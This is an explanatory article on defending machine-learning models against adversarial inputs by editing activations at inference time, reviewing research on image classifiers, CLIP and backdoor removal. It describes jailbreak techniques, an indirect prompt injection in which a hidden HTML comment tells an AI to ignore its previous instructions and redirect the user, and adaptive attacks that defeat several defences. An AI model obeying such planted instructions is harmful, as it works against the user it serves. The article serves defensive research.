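# Editing a model's activations at inference time to defend against adversarial inputs

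## Adversarial inputs, activations and adversarial training

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model misbehave. Examples include a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice and a passage of text that gets a chatbot to break its rules. The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) by training it on attacked inputs until it resists them. Another defence edits the model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the layers produce for a given input, and the edit is meant to cancel the attack's effect before it reaches the output. Researchers have tried such edits on image classifiers, on models such as CLIP that match images with text, and on language models.

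### Three examples

Adversarial inputs are best defined for images. A classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each possible class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. An attacker starts from a photograph that the model labels correctly, say of a cat, and makes small, carefully chosen changes to many pixels until some other class scores highest. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so under a budget of 4/255 a value of 120 may move to anything between 116 and 124. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that models misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger.

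The budget is a substitute for requiring that the picture still show the same thing, a condition nobody can define exactly. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the model isn't wrong to change its answer. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a per-pixel limit matches real threats poorly, since a real attacker has no reason to respect it. They defend it as a minimum test, because a model that fails under such a tight limit will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

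A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a developer's restrictions on a language model's output. A user may wrap a forbidden request in fiction, encode it in a scheme such as base64, or append a string of characters that a search program has found to make a reply beginning with "Sure" more likely. The taxonomy of attacks by the US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists all of these. No limit ε applies to the prompt, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever the question looked like, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*. The attacker may therefore write anything. There is also no formula for harm, so evaluators commonly ask another language model to judge the replies. They then report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted.

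An indirect prompt injection reaches a model through material it reads for a user. Suppose a user asks an agent, a language model that can browse and operate tools, to summarise a web page. The page's owner has placed a sentence in an HTML comment telling any AI system to ignore its previous instructions and send the user to another site. Browsers do not display comments, so the user does not see the sentence, but the agent may read it with the rest of the page. Greshake and colleagues introduced this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). It works because the model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, with no reliable marker to separate them. The attacker does not need access to the conversation, only a place to put the text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents and database records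 as such places.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet servers, and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions on about 11,700 pages. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not render. Many came from site owners who wanted to detect AI crawlers or keep them away from their content, so an injection need not be malicious. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish injections from jailbreaks by whose intent the attack defeats. A jailbreaking user works against the model's designer, while an injector is a third party who works against the user.

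### The attacker's problem and the training that answers it

For images, the attack is a well-posed optimisation problem. Let x be the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and δ the perturbation. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker wants to

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖∞ denotes the largest change to any single pixel value. The attack succeeds if some class other than y ends up with the highest score.

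Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this maximisation inside the training objective. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on unaltered data. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small after the attacker has done their worst:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

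where E is the average over images and labels. In practice the developer takes a batch of labelled images, attacks each one using the current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions, and starts again with fresh attacks, because the old ones aimed at weights that have since changed. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no perturbation within the budget could succeed. That guarantee extends only to the perturbations the developer allowed for, and training can only approximate the maximum. It is also expensive, since every training step now contains an attack. Language models lack a clean equivalent of the formula: there is no agreed set of permitted changes to a prompt and no agreed loss for harm.

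The usual method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which computes how the loss responds to each pixel value and moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. After each step it moves any value that has gone beyond ε back to the edge of the budget, and then it repeats the process:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + η · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ],

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, η is the step size and Π is the move back into the budget.

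PGD can miss adversarial inputs. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this partly to its fixed step size and partly to its usual loss function, cross-entropy. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant changes none of its answers, but it pushes the probability of the top class so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the model looks robust even though the same perturbations would still change its answers.

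Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, and one of them uses a loss that does not change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model repeatedly and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. AutoAttack needs no tuning, so researchers are not tempted to tune it badly against their own defences, and Croce and Hein propose it as the minimum test for any new defence. They intended it for ordinary, fixed models. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) warn that it was not designed for defences that run their own optimisation on each input.

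### Activations and four ways to edit them

Each layer of a neural network transforms the vector it receives into a new vector, called its activation, and passes that to the next layer. In an image classifier, the last activation determines the class scores. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each produces a final vector, called an embedding, that represents the image or text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the nearest. A small perturbation of the pixels causes errors by changing these vectors. If the defender can change them back, the later stages of the model will work as usual.

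Language models are transformers, and their activations have a structure that makes them convenient to edit. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts out representing the token alone. Each layer reads the stream, computes an output from it and adds that output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Information added by one layer remains available to every later layer unless one of them removes it. A vector that a defender adds at layer 15 therefore reaches later layers in the same way as the output of the model's own layers.

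An activation intervention changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Most interventions build on one of four formulas, where h is the activation before the edit and h′ is the activation after it. The table applies each formula to a toy two-coordinate activation, h = (3, 1).

| Edit | Formula | Defender's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a vector | h′ = h + αv | v = (−1, 0), α = 2 | (1, 1) |
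| Project | h′ = Ph | P deletes the first coordinate | (0, 1) |
| Mask | h′ = m·h | m = (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| Move towards an anchor | h′ = h + α(a − h) | a = (1, 1), α = 0.5 | (2, 1) |

The standard method for language models is to add a vector to the activations, which researchers call steering. The steering vector v is a direction in activation space that pushes behaviour one way, and the dose α sets how far the activation moves along it. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to compute v. The defender collects prompts that show the unwanted behaviour and prompts that show the wanted behaviour, averages each group's activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts the unwanted average from the wanted one. Variants described in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) include Activation Addition, which uses a single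 pair of contrasting prompts and adds the vector at one token, and Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every token during generation. Both apply the same shift to every input, regardless of its original activations. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several reports that a single fixed dose often works poorly across varied inputs.

A projection keeps the part of an activation h that lies in a chosen set of directions and discards the rest. To delete a single direction u of length 1, the defender computes h′ = h − (u·h)u, which subtracts as much of u as h contains. An activation that contains none of u is unchanged, whereas adding a fixed steering vector would change it. The defender can also use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, on clean data to choose which directions to keep. The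 defender then assumes that clean activations stay close to those directions and that an attack pushes activations away from them.

Masking multiplies each coordinate by its own factor. A factor of 0 sets the coordinate to zero, and a factor of 1 leaves it unchanged. A mask of only zeros and ones projects the activation onto the subspace spanned by the coordinate axes it keeps, so it suits networks in which individual coordinates have their own meaning. The residual stream is a poor candidate because, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating its axes and adjusting the weights to match would not change the model's behaviour. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) includes a similar method as a baseline, which rescales each coordinate, adds a constant, and moves the activation part of the way to the result.

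The last edit pulls the activation h towards a reference point, the anchor a. With α = 0 the activation is unchanged, with α = 1 it becomes the anchor, and with a larger α it moves past the anchor. The direction of the move depends on h, and therefore on the input. In *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), the anchor also depends on the input. It is the average embedding of several copies of the image, each with random noise added, and the method moves the original embedding towards this average and past it.

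### What the attacker knows

A defender can test one of these edits against two kinds of attacker. A defence-unaware attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises the loss of the original model, F, and the defender then runs the edited model, F′, on the result. A defence-aware attacker, whom much of the literature calls adaptive, maximises the loss of F′ itself. An attacker may have every weight of the original model and still be defence-unaware, if the attack takes no account of the edit. The attack in *ReACT-CLIP* is defence-unaware because it precedes the correction and does not observe it.

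Carlini and colleagues regard success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum, which doesn't suggest that the defence will withstand stronger attacks. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a system must stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, but it must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each input meets these conditions, but a fixed vector added to a network's output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A steering vector is added deeper in the model and is harder to recover this way, but anyone with the weights can compute one using public methods.

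Robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that a model classifies correctly, depends on the attack as much as on the model, whereas measuring clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs it classifies correctly, requires only a test set. If a weak attack makes a model misclassify 40 of 100 images and a stronger attack with the same budget makes it misclassify 90, its robust accuracy is 60% by the first test and 10% by the second. The true figure may be lower still, because a better attack might succeed on more images. Croce, Gowal and colleagues state this formally, noting that an attack that falls short of the worst case gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A robust accuracy figure therefore has no definite meaning unless it is reported with the attack, the budget and the attacker's knowledge of the defence.

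### The appeal of editing activations

Adversarial training takes data, hardware and time. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) calls adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP "prohibitively costly". An activation intervention needs no retraining, only the ability to read and change activations. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how this works for steering, where the operator shifts the state at one layer and the remaining layers process it as usual. Anyone who serves the weights can do this, including a company that has downloaded an open model but could not afford to train one, while a customer who can reach a model only through its maker's interface generally cannot. The operator can also vary the strength of the edit, remove it at any time, or add a gate, a rule that decides for each input whether to intervene.

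The gain from such a defence must survive an attacker who adapts to it. Many earlier defences have failed that test, which is an obvious reason for doubt. All four edits are simple functions with simple gradients once their settings are fixed, so PGD can run through the edited model much as it runs through the original. If an edit involves random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. An attacker facing a fixed steering vector needs a perturbation that moves the activation far enough to offset the defender's shift, and one facing a projection needs a perturbation that acts through the directions that P keeps. The edit protects the model only if no such perturbation exists within ε, and testing with attacks built for the unedited model is not enough to settle whether one exists.

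## Projecting and masking activations in image classifiers

An example with two coordinates shows how a projection makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. Suppose a classifier's last activation is h = (h₁, h₂) and its score is w·h, with w = (1, 2). The classifier outputs "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Every clean image has h₂ = 0, so clean images differ only in h₁. One photograph of a cat gives h = (1, 0) and a score of 1.

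An attacker changes the pixels, which shifts h. A shift of (0, −1) moves the activation to (1, −1) and the score to 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier outputs "dog". If the defender projects the activation onto the first axis, h₂ returns to 0 and the classifier outputs "cat" again. The projection doesn't affect clean images, since their h₂ is already 0. But the attacker could choose a shift of (−1.2, 0), which moves the activation to (−0.2, 0). This point lies on the first axis, so the projection doesn't change it and the classifier still outputs "dog".

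The projection helps the defender by forcing the attacker to shift the activations further. Without it, the shortest shift that brings the score to 0 is (−0.2, −0.4), directly against w, with a length of 1/√5, or about 0.447. A slightly longer shift in the same direction flips the answer. With the projection, only h₁ affects the score, so the attacker must move h₁ by 1, more than twice as far. For activations that lie in the kept directions, the required distance grows by a factor of ‖w‖/‖Pw‖, where P is the projection. With w = (2, 1), the factor would be only 1.12, because that classifier relies less on the axis that the projection deletes. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, analyse the effect more generally and conclude that projection widens a classifier's margin, the distance from a clean input to the nearest point where the answer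 changes.

However, the attacker's budget limits changes to the pixels, not the activation. If changes within ε can move h₁ by at most 0.6, the projection stops every attack on this photograph, but if they can move it by 1.2, an attacker who knows about the projection still succeeds. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found attacks of this kind against Defense-GAN, a defence that projects images rather than activations. Defense-GAN replaces each picture of a handwritten digit with the closest picture that an image generator can produce. They found that some of the generator's own pictures are close to a real digit and still fool the classifier, and a perfect projection would leave those unchanged.

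### Closed-loop control

A defender can correct the activation at any layer of a deep network, but a correction at one layer changes the input to every later layer. Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, therefore choose all the corrections together. They use control theory, the engineering field that studies how to measure a system's state and adjust it as it runs. Their method adds an offset uₜ at each layer t and recomputes the offsets for every image.

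Chen and colleagues first model normal activations by running clean training images through the network and fitting a reconstruction function Eₜ for each layer. The linear version of Eₜ projects an activation onto the main principal components of the clean activations. The nonlinear version is an autoencoder, a small network that compresses an activation and then expands it again, so it can fit clean activations that lie near a curved surface. Both versions reconstruct clean activations well, so the gap between an activation xₜ and its reconstruction indicates how far an attack has pushed xₜ from the clean data.

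When an image arrives, the defender looks for the offsets that minimise

Σₜ ( ‖Eₜ(xₜ) − xₜ‖² + uₜᵀRuₜ ),

where the sum runs over the layers and R sets the price of a large offset. The correct label does not appear, because nobody knows it at that point. A clean image has a small reconstruction gap to begin with, so it should receive almost no correction. The solver runs the image forward through the network, works backward to find how each offset affects the gaps at later layers, adjusts the offsets and repeats. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with 1,500 synthetic data points and a network whose hidden layer has two dimensions. After 1,000 rounds, accuracy on the attacked points rose from 86% to 100%.

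On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they reported robust accuracy of 50% at ε = 2/255 and 11% at the more usual 8/255. Their attacks were defence-unaware. They argued that a defence-aware attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to steer the offsets towards zero and compute gradients through the whole correction procedure. Croce and colleagues reject both arguments. An attack can succeed while the offsets are far from zero. In the two-coordinate example, a shift of (−1.2, −0.3) makes the defender add 0.3 back along the second axis, and the output is still "dog". The attacker can also use approximate gradients, by running the defence and treating the resulting offsets as constants when computing how the pixels affect the loss.

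Chen and colleagues had not released their trained models, so Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defence on their own network, with 89.1% clean accuracy. They first attacked the undefended network with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 2/255. Its accuracy fell to 0%, while the defended network classified 34.5% of the same perturbed images correctly. When they ran the 20 steps against the defended network, using the approximate gradients, robust accuracy fell to 9.5%. A stronger version of PGD from AutoAttack reduced it to 5.6%. The defence made each prediction take 59 times as long.

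The rebuilt defence may be weaker than the original, since it reached 34.5% where Chen and colleagues had reported 50%, and some of the original settings were undocumented. But this difference cannot explain the fall from 34.5% to 5.6%, because both results came from the same network and only the attack changed.

### Robust Feature Inference

Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much clean activations vary along them and ignores how the classifier uses them. In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) account for both, and they edit only φ(x), the last activation before the class scores. The score for class c is β_c·φ(x), where β_c is the vector of last-layer weights for that class.

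The defender computes φ for all the training images and forms Σ, the average of φφᵀ, which the authors call the feature covariance. Its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the mean squared size of the training activations along uᵢ. Each direction then gets a score for each class:

s_c(uᵢ) = λᵢ(β_c·uᵢ)².

A direction scores highly if clean activations are large along it and the class weights use it. The defender keeps the K highest-scoring directions for each class, combines them across classes, and projects φ(x) onto their span.

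If the weights are again (1, 2) and clean activations have a mean square of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the scores are 1 × 1² = 1 and 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. With K = 1, the defender therefore keeps the first axis. If the mean square along the second axis were 0.5, that axis would score 0.5 × 2² = 2 and the defender would keep it instead, although principal component analysis would still keep the first.

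Singh and colleagues expect high-scoring directions to be robust because of a bound they prove. They define the robustness of a projected feature by how well its class score agrees with the true label when an attacker has made the worst change of size Δ to the input, averaged over images. For a projection P, they show that this is at least

β_cᵀΣPβ_c − LΔ‖β_c‖√(σ² + β_cᵀΣβ_c),

where L limits how fast φ can change as the input changes and σ² limits the noise in the labels. P appears only in the first term. If P keeps a set of eigenvectors, that term equals the sum of their scores, so keeping the highest-scoring directions makes the bound as large as possible.

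The argument's weak point is that its second term, which represents the attacker, is the same for every projection, as if the attacker could move the activation equally far in all directions. The ranking therefore depends only on how much each direction contributes on clean data. Singh and colleagues prove that the same score measures how informative a direction is for clean images. This helps explain why deleting low-scoring directions does little harm, but it is weaker evidence that the attacker cannot exploit the directions that remain. The proof also simplifies classification to a regression problem with a linear last layer.

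The projection adds almost nothing to the running time because the defender can build it into the last layer's weights once and reuse them for every image. In the two-coordinate example, projecting h and then applying the weights (1, 2) gives the same score as applying (1, 0) to h itself. On a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the time per image went from 0.3692 to 0.3703 milliseconds. The method is therefore as much a small edit to the weights as to the activations, though it involves no training. The result is an ordinary fixed network, the kind for which Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack.

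The next table gives results from Singh and colleagues for a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The attack is 40 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, and all figures are percentages. The last two columns differ in the network the attacker optimised against.

| Training of the network | Clean accuracy, before → after projection | Robust accuracy, no projection | With projection, attack built on original network | With projection, attack built on projected network |
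|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.3 → 88.5 | 1.0 | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5 → 83.2 | 42.2 | 46.0 | 43.3 |
| Adversarial (interpolated) | 91.9 → 91.3 | 44.8 | 49.1 | 47.0 |
| Adversarial (Carlini–Wagner loss) | 85.2 → 84.9 | 40.1 | 45.5 | 42.3 |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 81.2 → 80.7 | 51.9 | 54.3 | 53.5 |

Singh and colleagues report an average gain of about 2 points. For the PGD-trained network, the projection seems to add 3.8 points when the attacker is unaware of it and adds 1.1 when the attacker is aware. For the network with standard training, it lowers clean accuracy by 6.75 points and achieves a robust accuracy of 4.4%, which is too low to be useful in practice. Adversarial training alone gives the same architecture a robust accuracy above 40%.

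The gains are even smaller on stronger models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. On one of its CIFAR-10 models, the projection raised that accuracy from 59.5% to 60.7%, or to 61.0% with a better choice of K. On a model for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the projection raised it from 31.1% to 31.3%, or to 31.9% with a better choice of K.

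A related edit did slightly better on the leaderboard's top models. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) suppress small deviations of each feature from its mean by adding an operation after the activation functions of an adversarially trained network. They reason that these deviations matter little to the network's normal work but carry much of the attacker's perturbation. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10, from 42.67% to 44.78% on CIFAR-100, and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, a much larger set of full-sized photographs.

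### Masking at random

A mask acts on single coordinates, which in an image classifier are the outputs of individual neurons. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) choose the mask at random each time the network runs. They treat attack and defence as a game in which a predictable defender is at a disadvantage because the attacker can anticipate what it will do.

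At each layer the method draws neurons r times with replacement, and a neuron's chance in each draw is proportional to the size of its activation:

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ|hₖ|.

Neurons that are never drawn are set to 0. The method divides each remaining activation by its probability of being kept, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, where pⱼ is the probability of picking neuron j in a single draw and r is the number of draws. This makes the activation's average over many runs equal its original value. With activations of 6, 3 and 1 and three draws, the probabilities of being kept are 0.936, 0.657 and 0.271. The smallest activation is usually set to 0, but when it is kept, it increases from 1 to about 3.7. Because large activations are nearly always kept, Dhillon and colleagues could apply the method to a trained network without retraining it.

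Most of their tests used a single-step gradient attack. On an adversarially trained network, pruning made little difference for small perturbations but added almost 8 points of accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel value by 16 or 32. However, a single step is a weak attack on a randomised network. Athalye and colleagues used an iterative attack that averaged the gradient over ten random masks at every step. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 (about 4/255) and to 0% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255).

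The attackers had tested an incorrect version of stochastic activation pruning. Dhillon and colleagues classified each image by averaging the network's output over many random masks, but the re-implementation did not. To keep clean accuracy at about 83%, the attackers then doubled the number of draws, which weakened the pruning. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020), written by the defence's first author and one of the attackers, reports that the 2018 attack does not work on the correct version. Even after 10,000 steps, it produced the attacker's chosen label less than half the time.

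The defence was broken soon after the correction. Dhillon and Carlini noticed that images optimised against the original, unpruned network fooled the pruned network 70% of the time. This attack did better than the one designed for the defence, so the pruning was spoiling the attacker's gradients without removing the network's weaknesses. They then changed the attack to run images forward through the pruned network but compute gradients as if there were no pruning. Accuracy fell to 0.1% at ε = 0.031, which confirmed the original conclusion even though the original experiment was flawed.

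### Masking by importance

Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, choose neurons by their role in the network. They first measured how attacks change activations in five CIFAR-10 classifiers. When an attack succeeded, the neurons most important to the correct class lost 33% of their activation on average, and those most important to the wrongly predicted class gained 33%. Other neurons hardly changed. When an attack failed, the neurons for the correct class lost even more, 48%, but activation for other classes did not rise comparably. This suggested that a defense should focus on preventing that rise.

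Their method, IG-Defense, ranks neurons for each class in one of two ways. The direct way is to switch off one neuron at a time and measure how far the class's score drops on images of that class. The faster way uses CLIP to rate how well each of a set of images matches the class name, then finds neurons whose activations follow those ratings. For a layer of 512 neurons, the direct way took 28 minutes and the CLIP-based way 2 minutes. The defender computes the ranking once for each network.

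The defender runs the network twice to classify an image. In the first run, the defender adds random noise to the image and uses the network's answer as a provisional label. In the second run, the image has no added noise, and a mask at the second-to-last layer keeps the neurons that rank highest for the provisional label, for example 50 out of 512. The mask reduces the others to nearly zero, so activation that the attacker has moved to another class's neurons has little effect. Using two runs doubles the running time, much less than the 59-fold increase from closed-loop control.

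The defence's main weakness is the provisional label, because if the first run gives the wrong class, the mask protects the wrong neurons. Kulkarni and Weng therefore tested the defence with nine attacks, six of them built against the original network and then tried on the defended one, and counted an image as robust only if all nine failed. They repeated the test with parts of the defence removed, on a CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy without any defence was 56.12%.

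| Version of the defence | AutoAttack only | All nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.17 | 56.12 |
| Noise, no mask | 56.19 | 56.14 |
| Noise, random mask | 56.20 | 56.15 |
| CLIP-based mask, no noise | 59.00 | 56.12 |
| CLIP-based mask with noise | 60.26 | 57.46 |
| Direct-ranking mask with noise | 59.61 | 57.88 |

Without noise, the mask seems to add almost 3 points under AutoAttack, but this gain disappears under the nine attacks. Any image that fools the original network also fools the first run, and the masked run then repeats the error. With noise, the first run sometimes recovers the correct label, and a gain of 1.3 to 1.8 points remains. The random mask adds nothing, so the choice of neurons matters.

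The same pattern holds across datasets. On models from RobustBench, the average gains under AutoAttack were 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, 4.9 on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on ImageNet. Kulkarni and Weng report an average gain of 1.5 points under the nine attacks, but only about 0.85 on ImageNet, even with the better ranking. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by a few tenths of a point.

All the models in these comparisons had already gone through adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 they scored between 50.5% and 57.7% under the strongest test before Kulkarni and Weng applied any mask. The mask needs no training, as its inventors emphasise, but it adds only one or two points to the robustness the models already had from adversarial training. Their results give no reason to think that it would make an ordinary network robust.

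### Vision transformers

Much larger gains appear in work on vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them as tokens. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of clean and attacked images layer by layer in ViT-B, a 12-layer model. The activations were nearly the same in the first three layers, diverged in the middle layers and differed sharply in the last three. They concluded that a defender should intervene early, before the difference grows.

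NeuroShield-ViT starts from pairs of clean and attacked images. It scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient and summing over the patches. It labels neurons "adversarial" if they rank near the top for the attacked image but not for the clean one, and multiplies their activations by a small factor such as 0.1. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ViT-B's accuracy under 100 steps of PGD rose from 11.7% to 71.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.0% to 85.7%. Damping neurons in the first layer alone brought most of the benefit. A list of neurons identified from ten classes also worked on the 100-class subset, with 60.0% accuracy under the same attack.

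Islam and colleagues report no attack designed with the defence in mind, and one of their results suggests that such an attack would do much better. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the undefended ViT-B's accuracy was 53.6% under a single-step attack, 23.4% under 20 steps of PGD and 15.6% under 100 steps, as expected, since more steps make a stronger attack. With the defence, accuracy instead rose with the number of steps, from 60.0% to 62.2% and then 72.3%. Athalye and colleagues list single-step attacks doing more damage than multi-step ones among the signs that an attack is failing for technical reasons. The extra steps probably fitted the perturbation more closely to the undefended network, so that even a modest change to the network made it less effective. Islam and colleagues say the defence may also disturb the attacker's gradients.

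They also report that NeuroShield-ViT beats adversarial training, which reached only 27.5% under the 100-step attack. But they trained that comparison model on the 200 image pairs they used to find adversarial neurons, whereas adversarial training normally uses a whole training set. They also tested on only 200 images per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points. That is small compared with a 60-point gain, so the missing defence-aware attack is the more serious problem.

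### Removing a backdoor trigger

Editing activations works much better against an attack that the attacker cannot revise, such as a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network during training, usually by adding doctored examples to the training data. The network behaves normally until an image contains a certain trigger, such as a small sticker on a traffic sign, and then it gives the label the attacker chose. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) undoes the trigger's effect by subtracting a vector from the activations at one layer.

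If the defender knows the trigger, the vector is easy to find. Ahlers and colleagues took 100 clean images, added the trigger to each and averaged the resulting change in activation:

b = (1/N) Σᵢ [ h(xᵢ with trigger) − h(xᵢ) ].

To repair an image, the defender replaces h with h − b and runs the remaining layers. Ahlers and colleagues tried this on 21 combinations of backdoor, network and dataset. In a CIFAR-10 network with BadNets, a classic sticker-like trigger, accuracy on triggered images rose from 5.3% to 91.7%, compared with 91.8% on clean images. In 10 of the 21 combinations, editing at the best layer brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of clean accuracy. In the worst case, accuracy reached 84.1% on triggered images, compared with 97.5% on clean images.

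The best layer for subtraction depends on the trigger. The network's response to BadNets was already consistent after the first layer. WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly, required subtraction at a deeper layer. On the same CIFAR-10 network, subtraction gave 13% and 7% at the two earliest positions tested and 90% at the third.

In practice the defender would rarely know the trigger, so FIRE estimates its effect on activations from images that a separate detector has flagged as suspicious. It compares their average activation with that of 100 clean images, and compares each flagged image with a blurred and recoloured copy, since such changes tend to damage triggers more than real content. It updates the estimate with each flagged image. On the same CIFAR-10 network, accuracy ranged from 4% to 29% on the first triggered image, depending on the backdoor, and from 64% to 86% by the tenth.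 Over all 21 combinations, accuracy at the tenth image ranged from 42% to 89%. FIRE took 11 to 27 milliseconds per image. ZIP, which cleans the image with a generative model, took 1.4 to 1.5 seconds and was less accurate than FIRE in every combination by the tenth image.

A backdoor trigger has to work on almost any image, so the network learns a similar response to it each time. Averaging over many images cancels their individual content and leaves that shared response. Perturbations optimised separately for each image may have no shared response. In the two-coordinate example, the shortest attack on the cat at (1, 0) shifts the activation by about (−0.2, −0.4), and the shortest attack on a dog at (−1, 0) shifts it by about (0.2, 0.4). These shifts average to zero, leaving no common vector to subtract. Even if a defender found a useful vector, an attacker who knew about the defence could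 optimise new perturbations against the edited network, whereas a backdoor is fixed once the network is in use.

An attacker who expected this defence could still plan for it during training. InputAware, one of the tested backdoors, gives each image its own trigger and was among the hardest to remove. Subtraction had little effect on it in the early layers, and it produced the worst case of 84.1%. The defence also depends heavily on the detector. FIRE tries its layers in order and accepts the first edit that changes the network's answer, so if the detector flags a clean image that the network had classified correctly, any edit FIRE accepts will make the answer wrong.

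## Correcting the embeddings of attacked images

CLIP has no final layer of class weights, so a user can give it any list of classes. OpenAI trained its image network and its text network together on 400 million images with accompanying text, so that an image and a matching text get similar embeddings. Let f(x) be the embedding of a photograph x, and let tₖ be the embedding of the phrase for class k, such as "a photo of a cat". All embeddings have length 1, so the dot product f(x)·tₖ is the cosine of the angle between the image and phrase k. CLIP converts these similarities into probabilities:

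p(k | x) = exp(f(x)·tₖ / γ) / Σⱼ exp(f(x)·tⱼ / γ).

The temperature γ is typically 0.01, which magnifies small differences. If the photograph has a similarity of 0.28 with the cat phrase and 0.25 with the dog phrase, "cat" is about 20 (e³) times as probable as "dog". An attacker can therefore reverse a confident answer by moving the embedding only slightly. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, attacked CLIP with ten steps of PGD at ε = 1/255, and its average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 61.5% to 2.7%.

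Developers reuse CLIP's image network without further training in image search, object detection, segmentation, and chatbots that accept pictures, such as LLaVA. Changing the network's weights changes the embeddings that all these systems rely on. Adversarial fine-tuning, which continues CLIP's training on attacked images, also tends to overfit the network to the fine-tuning dataset.

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with three such methods on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. TeCoA trains the image network to match each attacked image with the text for its correct class. PMG-AFT adds two terms that keep the network close to the original CLIP. FARE trains without labels. TeCoA raised clean accuracy on TinyImageNet from 57.6% to 70.9%, but lowered average clean accuracy on the 16 other datasets from 61.5% to 40.3%. FARE lowered that average the least, to 51.0%.

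### Moving past the average of noisy copies

A defender can instead leave the weights alone and correct each image's embedding before CLIP compares it with the text. AOM, which Tong and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds random noise to M copies of the image and averages their embeddings to get an anchor:

a(x) = (1/M) Σᵢ f(x + σηᵢ),

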